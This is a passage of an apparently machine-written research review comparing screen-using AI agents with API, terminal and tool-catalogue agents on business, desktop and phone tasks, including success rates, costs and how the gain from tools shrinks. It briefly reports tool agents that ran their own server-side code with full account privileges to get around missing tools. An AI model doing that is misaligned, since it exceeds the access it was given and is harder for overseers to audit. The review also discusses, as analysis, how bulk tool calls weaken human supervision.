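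These results are mainly of historical interest now, because GPT-4o was poor at browsing and the browsing agent was basic. The paper also lists two more elaborate web agents from the same period that scored 35.5% and 36.5%, well above the API agent, although one of them used prompts inspired by the benchmark's own tasks. The API agent cost about $1.20 per task, against $0.10 for browsing, because its prompt had to describe hundreds of endpoints. Giving the browsing agent API access as well added 24 percentage points but made it more than ten times as expensive to run, so the 24 points don't measure the capability gain at an equal budget.

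### Full API access now roughly ties with the browser

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with much stronger models. The 729 tasks covered three business platforms, with 330 on ServiceNow (used by companies to run IT support), 192 on GitLab, and 207 on ERPNext (used for things like invoices, stock and staff records). Typical tasks were reporting an incident, sorting a list or ordering a laptop from the company catalogue. The researchers reset the platform before each task, and afterwards a script checked the platform's records or the agent's answer.

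Each of four models worked as three kinds of agent:

- A web agent operated the platform through a browser.
- A terminal agent had a command line and some file storage. It mostly used them to send API requests. On ServiceNow, 97.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's commands ran `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests.
- A tool agent had the ready-made tools from a widely used open-source MCP server for that platform.

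The table gives the share of all 729 tasks that each agent completed and its average cost per task.

| Model | Web agent | Terminal agent | Tool agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

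The web and terminal agents had similar success rates with three of the four models, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better with a terminal. Opus 4.6's web agent led by 1.2 percentage points, but the standard error of each success rate is about 1.5 points, so that lead could be due to chance. With every model, the terminal agent cost less than the web agent, from about an eighth to a little under half as much. The terminal agents were also faster, averaging 53 to 96 seconds per task, compared with 106 to 123 for the web agents.

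Neither interface was very reliable. The ServiceNow tasks come in 33 types, with ten variations of each. With Opus 4.6, the web agent completed all ten variations for 48.4% of the types, and the terminal agent did so for 40.6%. With GPT-5.4, the web agent managed 15.2% and the terminal agent 45.5%. A company that wanted to hand over a whole type of job would find that, with either interface, the agent sometimes fails on many types.

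The web agents in this experiment had more than the visible screen to work with. Playwright's MCP server gave them accessibility trees as well as screenshots and let them run JavaScript in the page, and the researchers left its tools for clicking at coordinates switched off. The results are therefore good evidence about working through a web interface but weak evidence about working from pixels alone. The tasks were also simple, and most needed only a handful of API calls.

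All eight authors work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the three platforms and has a commercial interest in how agents access business software. But they published their tasks and code, and they adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from benchmarks designed for web agents, so it seems unlikely that they picked tasks to favor the API.

### Why the ready-made tools did worst

Only the tool agents had an interface made for AI agents, and they completed about half as many tasks as the others. The main reason is poor tool coverage, meaning that their tools provided too few of the operations the tasks needed.

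None of the ServiceNow server's 83 tools could order from the catalogue, read a dashboard chart, open a particular page, act as another user, or handle hardware and problem records. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 required one of these actions. The server's configuration file listed further tools, but 11 of them had no code.

Bechard and colleagues describe agents trying to order an iPad Pro. The tool agent found the iPad in the catalogue but had no way to order it, so it filed a support ticket. The web agent got lost in a page embedded in another page. The terminal agent garbled its first requests and sent some to addresses that didn't exist. It then wrote the order to a temporary file, tried other addresses and got the order through, at about a tenth of the web agent's cost.

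On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the tool agents had no tool for the request they needed to make, so they used a tool for creating scripts and ran their own code on the server, with all the privileges of the account they were using. Running code this way is harder to audit than making the ordinary request.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers recalculated the results for the 444 tasks that all three kinds of agent could in principle do. With Opus 4.6, the tool agent completed 60.0% of these tasks, the web agent 78.7% and the terminal agent 78.8%. The gap between the tool and terminal agents fell from 39.5 points to 18.8, so missing tools explain roughly half of the original gap. Much of the rest seems to come from tools that exist but do too little. For example, a tool for reporting incidents might accept only a few fields when the API beneath it accepts dozens.

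The researchers then gave two of the models a single tool, `api_call`, which can send any request to the platform's API. These agents had no command line and nowhere to store files.

| Model | One general tool | Terminal agent | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5%, $0.15 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2%, $0.25 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |

One general tool closed the whole gap and matched Opus 4.6's web agent at about a sixteenth of the cost. The problem is therefore a catalogue of narrow tools, each covering only what its author thought of, and not MCP itself, since a developer could offer a general tool like this through MCP. The ERPNext server had just seven tools, but they could read, create and update records of any kind. Tool agents completed 56–69% of the tasks there, compared with 12–19% on ServiceNow.

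This comes close to testing the argument directly, because it separates an agent-specific interface from the ordinary API beneath it. Compared with full access to the API from a terminal, the ready-made catalogues lowered success by 35 to 40 points. The single tool left success about the same and cut the cost by roughly three quarters. So here the agent-specific layer didn't let agents do anything they couldn't already do with the API, although a well-designed one made the work cheaper. The single tool might do worse on bigger jobs, because an agent with only `api_call` has to go back to the model for each record it updates, whereas a terminal agent can update a hundred with one short script.

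Agents can also build a little infrastructure for themselves. In another experiment, a terminal agent running Sonnet 4.6 kept a folder of notes, which the paper calls skills, and carried it from one task to the next. Its success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1%, and its cost fell from $0.56 to $0.38 per task. It wrote 38 files, mostly about problems it had run into, such as an ERPNext setting that does the opposite of what its name suggests. Access to the platforms' official documentation did not clearly help Sonnet 4.6, whose success rate with it was 71.8%. The researchers ran the note-taking experiment only once per platform, with the tasks in a fixed order, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

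### Desktop programs and incomplete commands

A comparison on desktop software had the same problem. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 programs, including the audio editor Audacity, the diagram editor draw.io and the LibreOffice suite. They adapted the tasks from an existing benchmark, replaced step-by-step directions with a description of the intended result, and dropped tasks that only one kind of agent could do.

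The screen agents saw only screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type, so this is a purer test of screen use than the one on business platforms. The command-line agents could make changes only through prepared commands for each program, taken from the CLI-Anything project. They weren't allowed to write scripts that edited files directly. The researchers enforced these rules through the agents' instructions.

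| Model | Through the screen | With prepared commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1%, 456 seconds | 24.3%, 254 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9%, 346 seconds | 24.3%, 249 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1%, 245 seconds | 25.2%, 209 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2%, 188 seconds |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | not tested | 69.3%, 163 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the best result on each side, 59.1% for the screen and 48.2% for commands, but the command-line agent had a newer model. For the three models they tested both ways, the screen led by 24 to 35 points. GPT-5.5 completed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same commands, so a better model can partly make up for poor tools.

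The researchers suspected that the commands were incomplete, so they measured how many of the tasks' success checks the commands covered. Each task has several checks, such as whether a saved project contains a track with the right name. GPT-5.5 went through the code for the checks and the commands, and people reviewed its work. They counted a check as covered only if the commands could reliably produce the saved result the check requires. The original commands covered 37.6% of the checks. GPT-5.5 still completed 48.2% of the tasks, probably because a command that only partly covers a check can be good enough for a particular task.

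GPT-5.5 then repaired the commands until they could satisfy every check, and the command-line agent's success rate rose to 69.3%. This is an upper bound on what filling the gaps would achieve for this model on these tasks, because GPT-5.5 was guided by the success checks, which showed which operations would matter and what form the saved files had to take. A developer writing commands for the public doesn't have those checks, and the repaired commands might do much worse on new tasks. But programmatic access in general could exceed 69.3%, since a stronger model might use the same commands better and an agent with fewer restrictions could write its own scripts.

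Even with complete coverage from the repaired commands, the agent failed almost a third of the tasks. Its success rate on web browsing tasks stayed at 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4 using the screen. It did slightly worse than before on documents and spreadsheets, by two or three tasks in each category.

The researchers also examined 80 failures from the best agent on each side and gave each failure one main cause. For the command-line agent, 93.8% came from commands that were missing or didn't work as described. In one case, a command for renaming objects in FreeCAD, a design program, crashed when it tried to open an ordinary FreeCAD file. Other failures came from details that the program would normally fill in. For example, an agent that had to add a sphere labelled "Planet" also used "Planet" as the sphere's internal name. FreeCAD would have used "Sphere", so the check couldn't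 find the object.

In 61.3% of its failures, the screen agent made a mistake in carrying out a procedure, such as doing steps in the wrong order or stopping before confirming a dialog. In the other 38.7%, it couldn't find the right menu or control. Adding the menu paths and the order of steps to 176 tasks raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%, although its average time to finish fell from 397 seconds to 315.

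### Which tasks suit which route

On some tasks every screen agent failed and every command-line agent succeeded, or the reverse. Zhou and colleagues describe one of each.

In the first, the agent has to draw a four-page diagram of a software system in draw.io. The pages contain three, four, three and two labelled shapes, and two connectors join the shapes on the first page. A command-line agent has to specify 18 things: four page names, 12 shapes and two connectors. A screen agent has to place each shape, type its label and draw the connectors, and most of these take several actions. The screen agents ran out of steps with much of the diagram missing. The success check covers only the diagram's structure, which is easy to describe in text.

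In the second, the agent has to add a track with four chapter labels ("Intro", "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Outro") to an Audacity project that contains five seconds of narration. The timing of the labels doesn't matter. The screen agents created a label track, typed the titles and saved the project. The command-line agents failed because their commands couldn't reliably add a label track to the saved project.

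Adding a command helps in only one of these two cases. Four text labels aren't hard to write with a command, but nobody had provided a working one. After the repairs, the command-line agent's success on audio tasks rose from 42.9% to 81.6%, higher than GPT-5.4's 73.5% on the screen. A screen agent would still have to make a long series of drags even with new commands.

Some tasks favour the screen for reasons that are harder to fix. On ServiceNow, an administrator can temporarily act as another user, which takes two clicks in the browser. Averaged over the four models, the web agents managed this 95% of the time and the terminal agents never did. The terminal agent sent a request to what looked like the right address and got a reply indicating success, but nothing changed, because the feature depends on browser cookies.

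Bechard and colleagues compared web and terminal agents in 18 task categories and found a statistically significant difference in only seven. The terminal agents won four of these, mostly tasks with many details to get right. They succeeded on 89% of ServiceNow tasks that involved filling in a form to create a record, against 67% for the web agents. The web agents won three, including GitLab tasks such as starring a project, which takes only a click on the website but requires an API user to look up an identifier first.

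The two kinds of agent often failed on different tasks, so an agent with both interfaces should do better than either. On ServiceNow with Sonnet 4.6, 55 tasks were completed only by the terminal agent and 51 only by the web agent. An agent that always picked the right interface would have completed 89.1% of the tasks. That is 55 of the 330 tasks, or about 17 percentage points, more than the web agent completed. But some of this gain is luck, because two runs of the same agent would also succeed on somewhat different tasks.

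The researchers built such a hybrid, and with Sonnet 4.6 it completed 72.1% of the ServiceNow tasks, slightly fewer than either agent alone. It used the browser for 82% of its actions, even though it was instructed to prefer the terminal for working with data. Sometimes it spent 30 to 50 browser actions adjusting a filter that the terminal agent could set with a few requests. Opus 4.6 chose between the browser and the terminal better. Across all three platforms, its hybrid completed 81.4% of tasks and its web agent 79.9%, a difference no larger than the standard error, but the hybrid cost $2.22 per task instead of $3.97.

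### What decides the winner

A little arithmetic shows why coverage matters so much. Let *c* be the share of tasks for which the tools provide everything needed, and *s* the agent's success rate on those tasks. If the agent always fails the rest, then

S(API) = *c* × *s*

The ready-made tools for ServiceNow covered 120 of 330 tasks, so *c* is about 36%. Without workarounds, even an agent that never made a mistake would complete only that share of the tasks with them, while the web agents completed between 62% and 78%.

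Commands can also cover so many tasks that the agent's skill limits success more than coverage does. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2026) tested coding agents that controlled Android phones entirely by typed commands. The researchers found command-line solutions for 103 of 116 tasks (88.8%). The exceptions included copying out a receipt from a photo and drawing freehand. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 80.9% of the solvable tasks, or 71.8% of all tasks. The best screen agent that the researchers could run scored 69.3%, but it used a different and much smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show that commands are better. The developers of another screen agent have reported 77.6%.

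When both routes offer the same operations, success rates usually differ little. The web and terminal agents on the business platforms are one example. Aggarwal and Welleck also gave the same models identical operations through on-screen controls or a text API, and the scores stayed within four points of each other on all four kinds of task. *OpenComputer* (2026), the benchmark from which Zhou and colleagues took their tasks, fits this pattern less well. It compares the two routes on 343 tasks in 14 programs that its researchers considered suitable for the command line. The screen agents succeeded more often, with GPT-5.4 at 75.2%, although the command-line agent was much faster. The programs may still have lacked some of the commands that the tasks needed.

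The choice of interface matters more when the model is weak. Bechard and colleagues repeated their experiment with two small open-weight models. Gemma-4-31B completed 46.1% of the tasks from a terminal but 25.0% through the browser, and Qwen-3.6-27B completed 54.5% from a terminal and 34.8% through the browser. Song and colleagues found a similar gap of about 20 points with GPT-4o, so the early advantage of APIs may have been due in large part to how badly models used web pages. The large models in these comparisons are all several releases old.

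Coverage therefore explains the largest differences, and the kind of task explains most of the remaining differences between strong agents. The screen covers more because companies already build it for their customers, who would complain if they couldn't place an order. A tool catalogue starts empty, and somebody has to think of each operation to add. Bechard and colleagues recommend that companies let the API do everything a user can do on the screen. Until recently that would have been a lot of tedious work, but GPT-5.5 did most of the repairs in the desktop experiment, so an incomplete catalogue that does worse than the screen today might soon be completed.

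## What does a screen-using agent gain from added tools, and does the gain shrink as models improve?

Testers can measure the capability gain by giving tools to a screen-using agent and counting how many more tasks it completes. In most tests of reasonably good screen agents, tools raised the completion rate by a few percentage points. The gain was far larger in software engineering and for some models that were bad at clicking. It seems to shrink as models improve, but part of the reason is that better models fail fewer tasks, which leaves less room for tools to help. Most of the direct measurements also used models that are now old.

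### How much tools add

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source programs, including the code editor VS Code, the 3D design program Blender and the flashcard program Anki. Because the researchers had the source code, they could detect success inside the program itself, for example when a debugger stopped on the right line. Each attempt had a 300-second limit.

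The agent completed 70.65% of the tasks with the screen alone, 53.23% with MCP tools alone and 75.12% with both, so adding tools to the screen gained about 4.5 percentage points. Given the first two scores, an agent that always picked the right route could have gained anywhere from 0 to 29 points, so the actual gain is near the bottom of the range. Part of the reason is missing tools, which limit the agent whether or not it also has a screen. The researchers attributed 48% of the tools-only agent's failures to poor tool coverage.

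The "screen" agent could also run typed commands, so the 4.5 points measure what MCP tools add to an agent that already has a screen and a terminal. This is close to the comparison needed to evaluate the argument about agent-specific interfaces.

The gain depended heavily on the length of the task, measured by how many steps a person needs on the screen.

| Steps for a person | Tasks | Screen | MCP tools only | Both |
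|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.41% | 63.01% | 90.41% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.29% | 51.81% | 74.70% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.56% | 40.00% | 51.11% |

These percentages amount to nine more completed tasks, seven of them among the 45 longest. Yan and colleagues' figures show that tools slightly raised success on tasks of 5 to 10 steps, and the overall score of 75.12% is consistent only with a rise. Yet they write that tools lowered success on these tasks, and they suspect that long tool descriptions led the agent into mistakes.

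Most of this gain may have come from speed. The screen agent ran out of time on about 11 tasks, compared with about one for the agent with tools. The number of failures the researchers blamed on weak reasoning hardly changed. With ten minutes per task instead of five, the screen agent might have done nearly as well.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, *OSWorld-MCP*, on the 361 usable tasks from the original OSWorld benchmark. At each step, agents could click, type or call one of 158 tools. To make the tools, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model write code to solve the benchmark's tasks, turned 72 working solutions into tools, and added others from existing MCP servers. Reviewers then removed duplicates and any tool useful for only one task. Many of the remaining tools began as solutions to these same tasks, so the results probably overstate the benefit of tools somewhat.

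The paper's abstract reports that added tools raised o3's score from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps per task, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50. The two examples therefore differ in step limit as well as model. The table below gives the results at both limits, averaged over three runs. Agent-S2.5 combines o3 with a separate model that locates things on the screen.

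| Agent | 15 steps: screen, then with tools | Gain | 50 steps: screen, then with tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8.3%, 20.4% | 12.1 | 12.8%, 25.2% | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4%, 20.5% | 13.1 | 13.3%, 27.2% | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4%, 15.8% | 4.4 | 13.9%, 14.8% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4%, 31.3% | 5.9 | 33.8%, 39.1% | 5.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9%, 32.0% | 4.1 | 34.0%, 38.4% | 4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2%, 35.3% | 5.1 | 40.1%, 43.3% | 3.2 |
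| Agent-S2.5 | 36.7%, 42.1% | 5.4 | 47.1%, 49.5% | 2.4 |

At equal budgets o3 still gained more than Claude, by a factor of about two at 15 steps and four at 50. Extra steps partly replaced tools for Claude and Agent-S2.5, whose gains fell when they had more time to click. They did nothing of the kind for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were so poor with the screen that more attempts hardly helped. (Jia and colleagues ran every model in the same set-up, which may have suited some models badly.)

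Gains of two or three points are close in size to the effects of incidental changes in how the tools are listed. Shuffling the order of the tool list raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate at 15 steps by 2.2 points, about as much as Agent-S2.5 gained at 50 steps from having the tools. Listing all 158 tools instead of only those for the program in use lowered Gemini's success rate from 20.5% to 15.5%.

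Tools again helped with long tasks. On tasks that require four rounds of tool use, Claude 4 Sonnet completed none with the screen alone and 16.7% with tools. That is a large improvement, but the agent was still too unreliable to trust with such tasks.

### Why agents leave tools unused

Jia and colleagues also report a "tool invocation rate" of at most 36.3%, which sounds as if even the best agent ignored its tools almost two-thirds of the time. The rate measures something else. Reviewers sorted the tasks into 250 that some tool makes more efficient and 111 that no tool does. The rate is then

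TIR = (*n*ₜ + *n*₉) / 361

where *n*ₜ is the number of tool-friendly tasks that the agent completed using a tool, and *n*₉ is the number of other tasks that it completed without one. A failed task counts against the agent whichever route it took, so the rate can never exceed the success rate. Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent with the 36.3%, completed 43.3% of the tasks. It therefore made the choice the reviewers favoured on about 84% of the tasks it completed.

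Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, counted tool calls directly. They tested two versions of Qwen3-VL, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 309 of the OSWorld-MCP tasks. Only one version writes out its reasoning before it acts. Over five runs each, adding the same tools raised that version's success rate from 30.5% to 34.5% but lowered the other's from 25.4% to 19.5%.

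Neither version used the tools much. The reasoning version called a tool on 55 of the 230 tasks that had a suitable one (23.9%). In the video player VLC, 16 of the 17 tasks had suitable tools, but neither version called any. The version without reasoning also made up tool names and more often said it had finished when it hadn't.

Some of the change in success can't have come from calling tools. The reasoning version's success on the VLC tasks rose from 24.7% to 40.0%, although it used no tools there. Judging by the results for each program, about 45% of the additional tasks it completed were in programs where it never called a tool. The other version's success in the image editor GIMP, which had no tools on offer, fell from 57.7% to 34.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to chance. A measured gain or loss of a few points may therefore reflect little more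 than extra text in the prompt.

Fan and colleagues think the models left useful tools unused because they already had a familiar way to do the job and their training hadn't taught them to use the tools instead. To test this, they trained the reasoning version further with a small reward for each new tool call that ran successfully. Its use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps, but none of the 48 tasks kept for testing changed lastingly from failure to success.

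The model had learned to call tools but not to use them well. Its calls almost always ran without an error, yet none of 23 calls to a find-and-replace tool and none of 16 calls to a format-conversion tool achieved what the task needed. The server reported success even when a search had matched no text, so the model received no sign that anything was wrong. Better reporting by the tools might fix some of these failures without any change to the model.

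The experiment shows that a tool catalogue can add little, or even do harm, when the agent can't use it well. A developer who tested only the weaker model would conclude that the tools were bad. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes tools helpful, because it compares only two small models, and they differ in more than whether they reason.

### Three generations of Claude

Testing whether the gain shrinks requires repeating the same experiment on successive models. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) did this for software engineering, using 300 tasks of 15 kinds in VS Code, from fixing bugs to changing the editor's settings. One agent could only look at the screen, click and type. The other could also edit files and run commands directly, and it saw screenshots only when it asked for them. Both had 20 steps per task.

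| Model | Screen only | With file and command tools | Gain | Shortfall closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.5% | 45.5% | 35.0 | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.7% | 49.4% | 31.7 | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22.3% | 50.7% | 28.4 | 37% |

The last column divides the gain by the distance between the screen-only score and 100%. The paper's text gives a screen-only score of 22.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which makes its gain 27.8 points. The gain fell quickly, by more than six points across models that Anthropic released over about seven months. If it kept falling at that rate, it would disappear in under three years.

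The gain is much larger here than on ordinary desktop tasks, partly because editing code with a mouse and keyboard is slow and fiddly, and 20 steps allow little of it. On a set of short function-writing exercises, the screen agent scored 25% and the agent with tools scored 100%. The added tools barely count as agent infrastructure, though, and the screen agent could in principle have opened a terminal inside VS Code and typed the same commands.

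Weaker models gained less than Claude did. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 1.1% to 8.9%, and GPT-4o from 5.3% to 32.6%. So across all the models, the gain first rises with model strength, because very weak models can't use tools well either, and then falls as better models need them less. Qwen2.5-VL's small gain on OSWorld-MCP also fits this pattern.

A breakdown by type of task makes the decline look less general. The figures are gains in percentage points.

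| Type of task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing code | 37.2 | 40.1 | 39.2 |
| Coding from pictures and other visual material | 46.8 | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| Specialised work, such as proving theorems | 38.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Editor settings and general engineering jobs | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.7 |

Nearly all of the decline came from visual tasks, such as coding a web page to match a picture. Claude's screen-only score on those rose from 8.3% to 37.3%. For ordinary code editing, the gain didn't shrink across the three models. Tools never helped with editor settings and similar jobs, and the agents that had tools used the screen for the settings tasks.

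Tools help partly by giving the agent knowledge of what the software can do. Claude completed 25% of a group of refactoring tasks, which involve reorganising code without changing what it does, and 75% once Aggarwal and Welleck told it to use the editor's own commands for renaming and moving things. They also turned on-screen features, such as a live preview of a web page, into text tools. An agent with only the file and command tools scored 48.1% on copying a page's design, and adding the new tools raised this to 79.5%. A stronger model might discover those features by itself, and the tools would then add less.

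### Is the gain shrinking or running out of room?

As screen agents improve, they leave fewer failures for tools to prevent. To separate this from a real loss of usefulness, write the gain as

G = R × (1 − S(screen))

where R is the share of the screen agent's shortfall that tools make up.

In the software engineering tests, R fell only slightly, from 39% to 37%. If it had stayed at 39%, the gain for Claude 4 Sonnet would still have fallen to about 30 points, a drop about 70% as large as the actual one. The arithmetic therefore mattered even though these scores were far from a ceiling.

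*StateAct* (2026), a more recent paper, shows the same thing with a single model. Its method, which prioritizes a program's internal state over screenshots, raised a 31-billion-parameter model's score from 66.9% to 81.1% on OSWorld-Verified and from 7.6% to 43.2% on the much harder OSWorld 2.0. The gain in percentage points was more than twice as large on the harder test, but the method closed a similar share of the gap to a perfect score on both, 43% on the easier test and 39% on the harder one. StateAct also changes how the agent keeps track of its plan, so the gains don't come purely from tools, but they show how misleading percentage points can be when tasks differ in difficulty.

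OSWorld-MCP has better evidence of a real decline in the gain from tools. At 50 steps, tools recovered about 14% of o3's shortfall, 5% of Claude 4 Sonnet's and under 5% of Agent-S2.5's, and all three agents failed at least half the tasks with or without tools. Agent-S2.5 uses o3 for its main decisions, but adds a better way of finding things on the screen and a more elaborate system around the model. It gained 2.4 points from tools, compared with 12.4 for o3 without those additions. So skill with the screen, rather than general intelligence, seems to make tools less valuable.

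Results on web tasks also suggest that the gain shrinks as models improve. Adding programmatic access closed about 28% of GPT-4o's shortfall on WebArena in 2024, but about 7% of Claude Opus 4.6's on business platforms in 2026. However, the tasks, tools, costs and starting agents all differed.

Tools can improve as well as models, as they did when Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair their commands. Most of these experiments keep the tools fixed while the models change, but in real companies both will change at once. It would therefore be a mistake to project the decline in gains from a fixed set of tools too far into the future.

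### Newer models through screens and APIs

In the most recent comparison relevant to the trend, published by Aggarwal and Welleck in November 2026, computer-use agents did physical tasks through purpose-built software. The comparison doesn't measure the capability gain, but a large lead for the API would have meant that tools could still help a lot.

The agents ran on Google's Gemini Flash models and entered four research competitions. In VLNVerse, the agent moves through a 3D scene to a place described in words. In DialNav, it finds its way by talking to a guide. In OpenSUN3D, it marks the part of a scanned room that somebody would touch to do a job, such as a drawer handle. In MeViSv2, it picks out objects in a video from a description of how they move. For a subset of tasks from each competition, the researchers gave the agent the same operations either as buttons and keyboard shortcuts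 or as a text API. Each competition has its own scoring method, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Competition | API | Screen | Screen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| DialNav | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| OpenSUN3D | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| MeViSv2 | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The agent scored higher with the screen in two competitions and with the API in the other two. The near-tie in MeViSv2 might be a ceiling effect, since both scores are around 95. A ceiling can't explain the near-tie in OpenSUN3D, where both scores are below 30. There the agent was probably struggling with the task itself or with the limits of the software that draws the outlines, which neither interface could help with.

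A bigger problem for the argument is that Aggarwal and Welleck built the screens themselves. They gave every API operation a matching control and left out anything irrelevant. In MeViSv2, for instance, the agent clicks an object once and the software traces it through the rest of the video. Commercial software is full of menus, pop-ups and controls that weren't designed for the agent's task. The result is good evidence that clicking in itself puts a capable agent at little disadvantage, but it doesn't show whether the screens companies already have are good enough.

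The experiment also provides less evidence about the trend than intended. Aggarwal and Welleck write that they compared successive generations of Gemini Flash to see how the gap changes, but they give only one set of scores. Their evidence for a trend comes from their earlier Claude results and from ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark by the company NeoCognition. Their one-sentence summary of that benchmark's finding is that the strongest agents do at least as well through the screen as through APIs.

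That result would be striking if it held for ordinary business software, but NeoCognition ran the test itself and gives no figures for the result. According to AI Engineer's profile of the company, *AI agents and specialized intelligence research*, NeoCognition develops agents that learn to specialize in the environments where they work, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge agents that work with existing software. The finding is plausible, since web and terminal agents also roughly tied on business platforms, but it is weak evidence by itself.

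### What a shrinking gain would mean for the overhang worry

If tools add 12 points for an agent that is bad at using screens but only two or three for one that is good at it, a strong agent that inherits a weak agent's tools can do little more with them than it could by clicking. The shrinking gain is therefore some evidence against the overhang worry, at least for tasks the agent could attempt through the screen.

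The gain from tools on a fixed set of short tasks is bound to shrink eventually as models improve, but users who find that an agent can handle five-step jobs will start giving it fifty-step ones. In MCPWorld, tools added nothing on the shortest tasks and almost 16 points on the longest. If that pattern holds, tools could remain valuable for the hardest tasks agents can do, even as their benefit shrinks on every individual benchmark. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving each generation of models tasks that are equally hard for it.

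Tools that agents ignore also create a small overhang. A company might install a catalogue of tools for an agent that, like Fan and colleagues' model, uses it on a quarter of the suitable tasks and often gets the details wrong. Because the agent rarely uses the tools, staff might not think much about what they permit. A later model that understands them could start using the whole catalogue as soon as it is deployed. This is the rising part of the curve, where a better model gains more from tools, and it applies wherever the company's current agent is still weak.

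As models improve, the gain in speed from tools may shrink less than the gain in success. On OSWorld-MCP with a 50-step limit, tools cut the average number of steps per task by 28% for o3 and 19% for Claude 4 Sonnet, although Claude's gain in success was about a quarter of o3's. Part of o3's reduction came from finishing tasks on which it would otherwise have used up its steps, so the difference between the two models' step savings may be smaller than these figures imply.

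Added tools should still save steps as models improve. Jia and colleagues give the example of installing an extension in VS Code, which takes at least four steps on the screen and one with a tool. A better model will make fewer mistakes during those four steps, but it still has to take them. The difference is trivial for one extension, but changing 10,000 customer records at four steps each would take 40,000 steps, while a tool that accepts the whole list might need one. The single request is harder to supervise, because an employee who is watching has almost no chance to stop it, but has a fair chance of noticing something wrong partway through 40,000 steps.

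## How much more does the screen cost in money and time?

With the same model, an agent usually takes more money and time to do a task through the screen than through an API. Published estimates put the screen's cost at about 2 to 45 times the API's, although in one 2024 test the screen was much cheaper. The gap depends mostly on how many times the agent calls its model and how much the model reads on each call.

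### What a screen agent pays for

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image that a model reads or writes. A screenshot can take thousands of tokens, while an API's reply may be only a few lines of text.

The model also keeps no memory between calls, so the application has to send it the instruction and the earlier steps again every time. If each step adds *s* tokens and the application never drops any, the model reads *s* tokens on the first call, 2*s* on the second and so on. Over *n* steps the total is

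*s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

At 2,000 tokens per step, a 10-step task takes 110,000 input tokens and a 50-step task takes 2.55 million, about 23 times as many for five times the steps. Providers often charge less for input they have just processed, so the cost rises more slowly than the token count. An API agent's history grows in the same way, but the agent usually takes fewer steps and adds fewer tokens at each one. Gu and colleagues found that command-line agents took about half as many steps as screen agents on phone tasks chosen to suit typed commands.

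Developers limit the growth by dropping old screenshots. Aggarwal and Welleck had their agent delete the oldest ten whenever it had collected twenty. Fan and colleagues tried keeping only the last four or the last two. They also tried replacing the screenshot after a successful tool call with a short text placeholder.

Dropping too many screenshots can increase an agent's total token use. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) describes a screen agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 that normally kept ten screenshots and used 1.64 million tokens per task. When it kept fewer, it read about 8% fewer tokens per step but needed 78 steps instead of 67 because it repeatedly lost its place. The total rose to 1.76 million tokens, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

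Model calls also take up most of the time. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents took tens of minutes on tasks that people do in a few, mainly because they called a large model to plan the next step and reflect on the last one. *OSWorld-Gold*, an earlier version of the same study, reports that steps late in a task could take three times as long as those at the start.

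The computer itself adds little of the delay. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed 56 combinations of model and settings on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, using identical virtual machines. GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting averaged 89.5 seconds per task, of which the agent's own thinking and processing took 75.7 seconds. Much of the rest was deliberate waiting, because testing software commonly pauses for about two seconds after an action to let the program respond.

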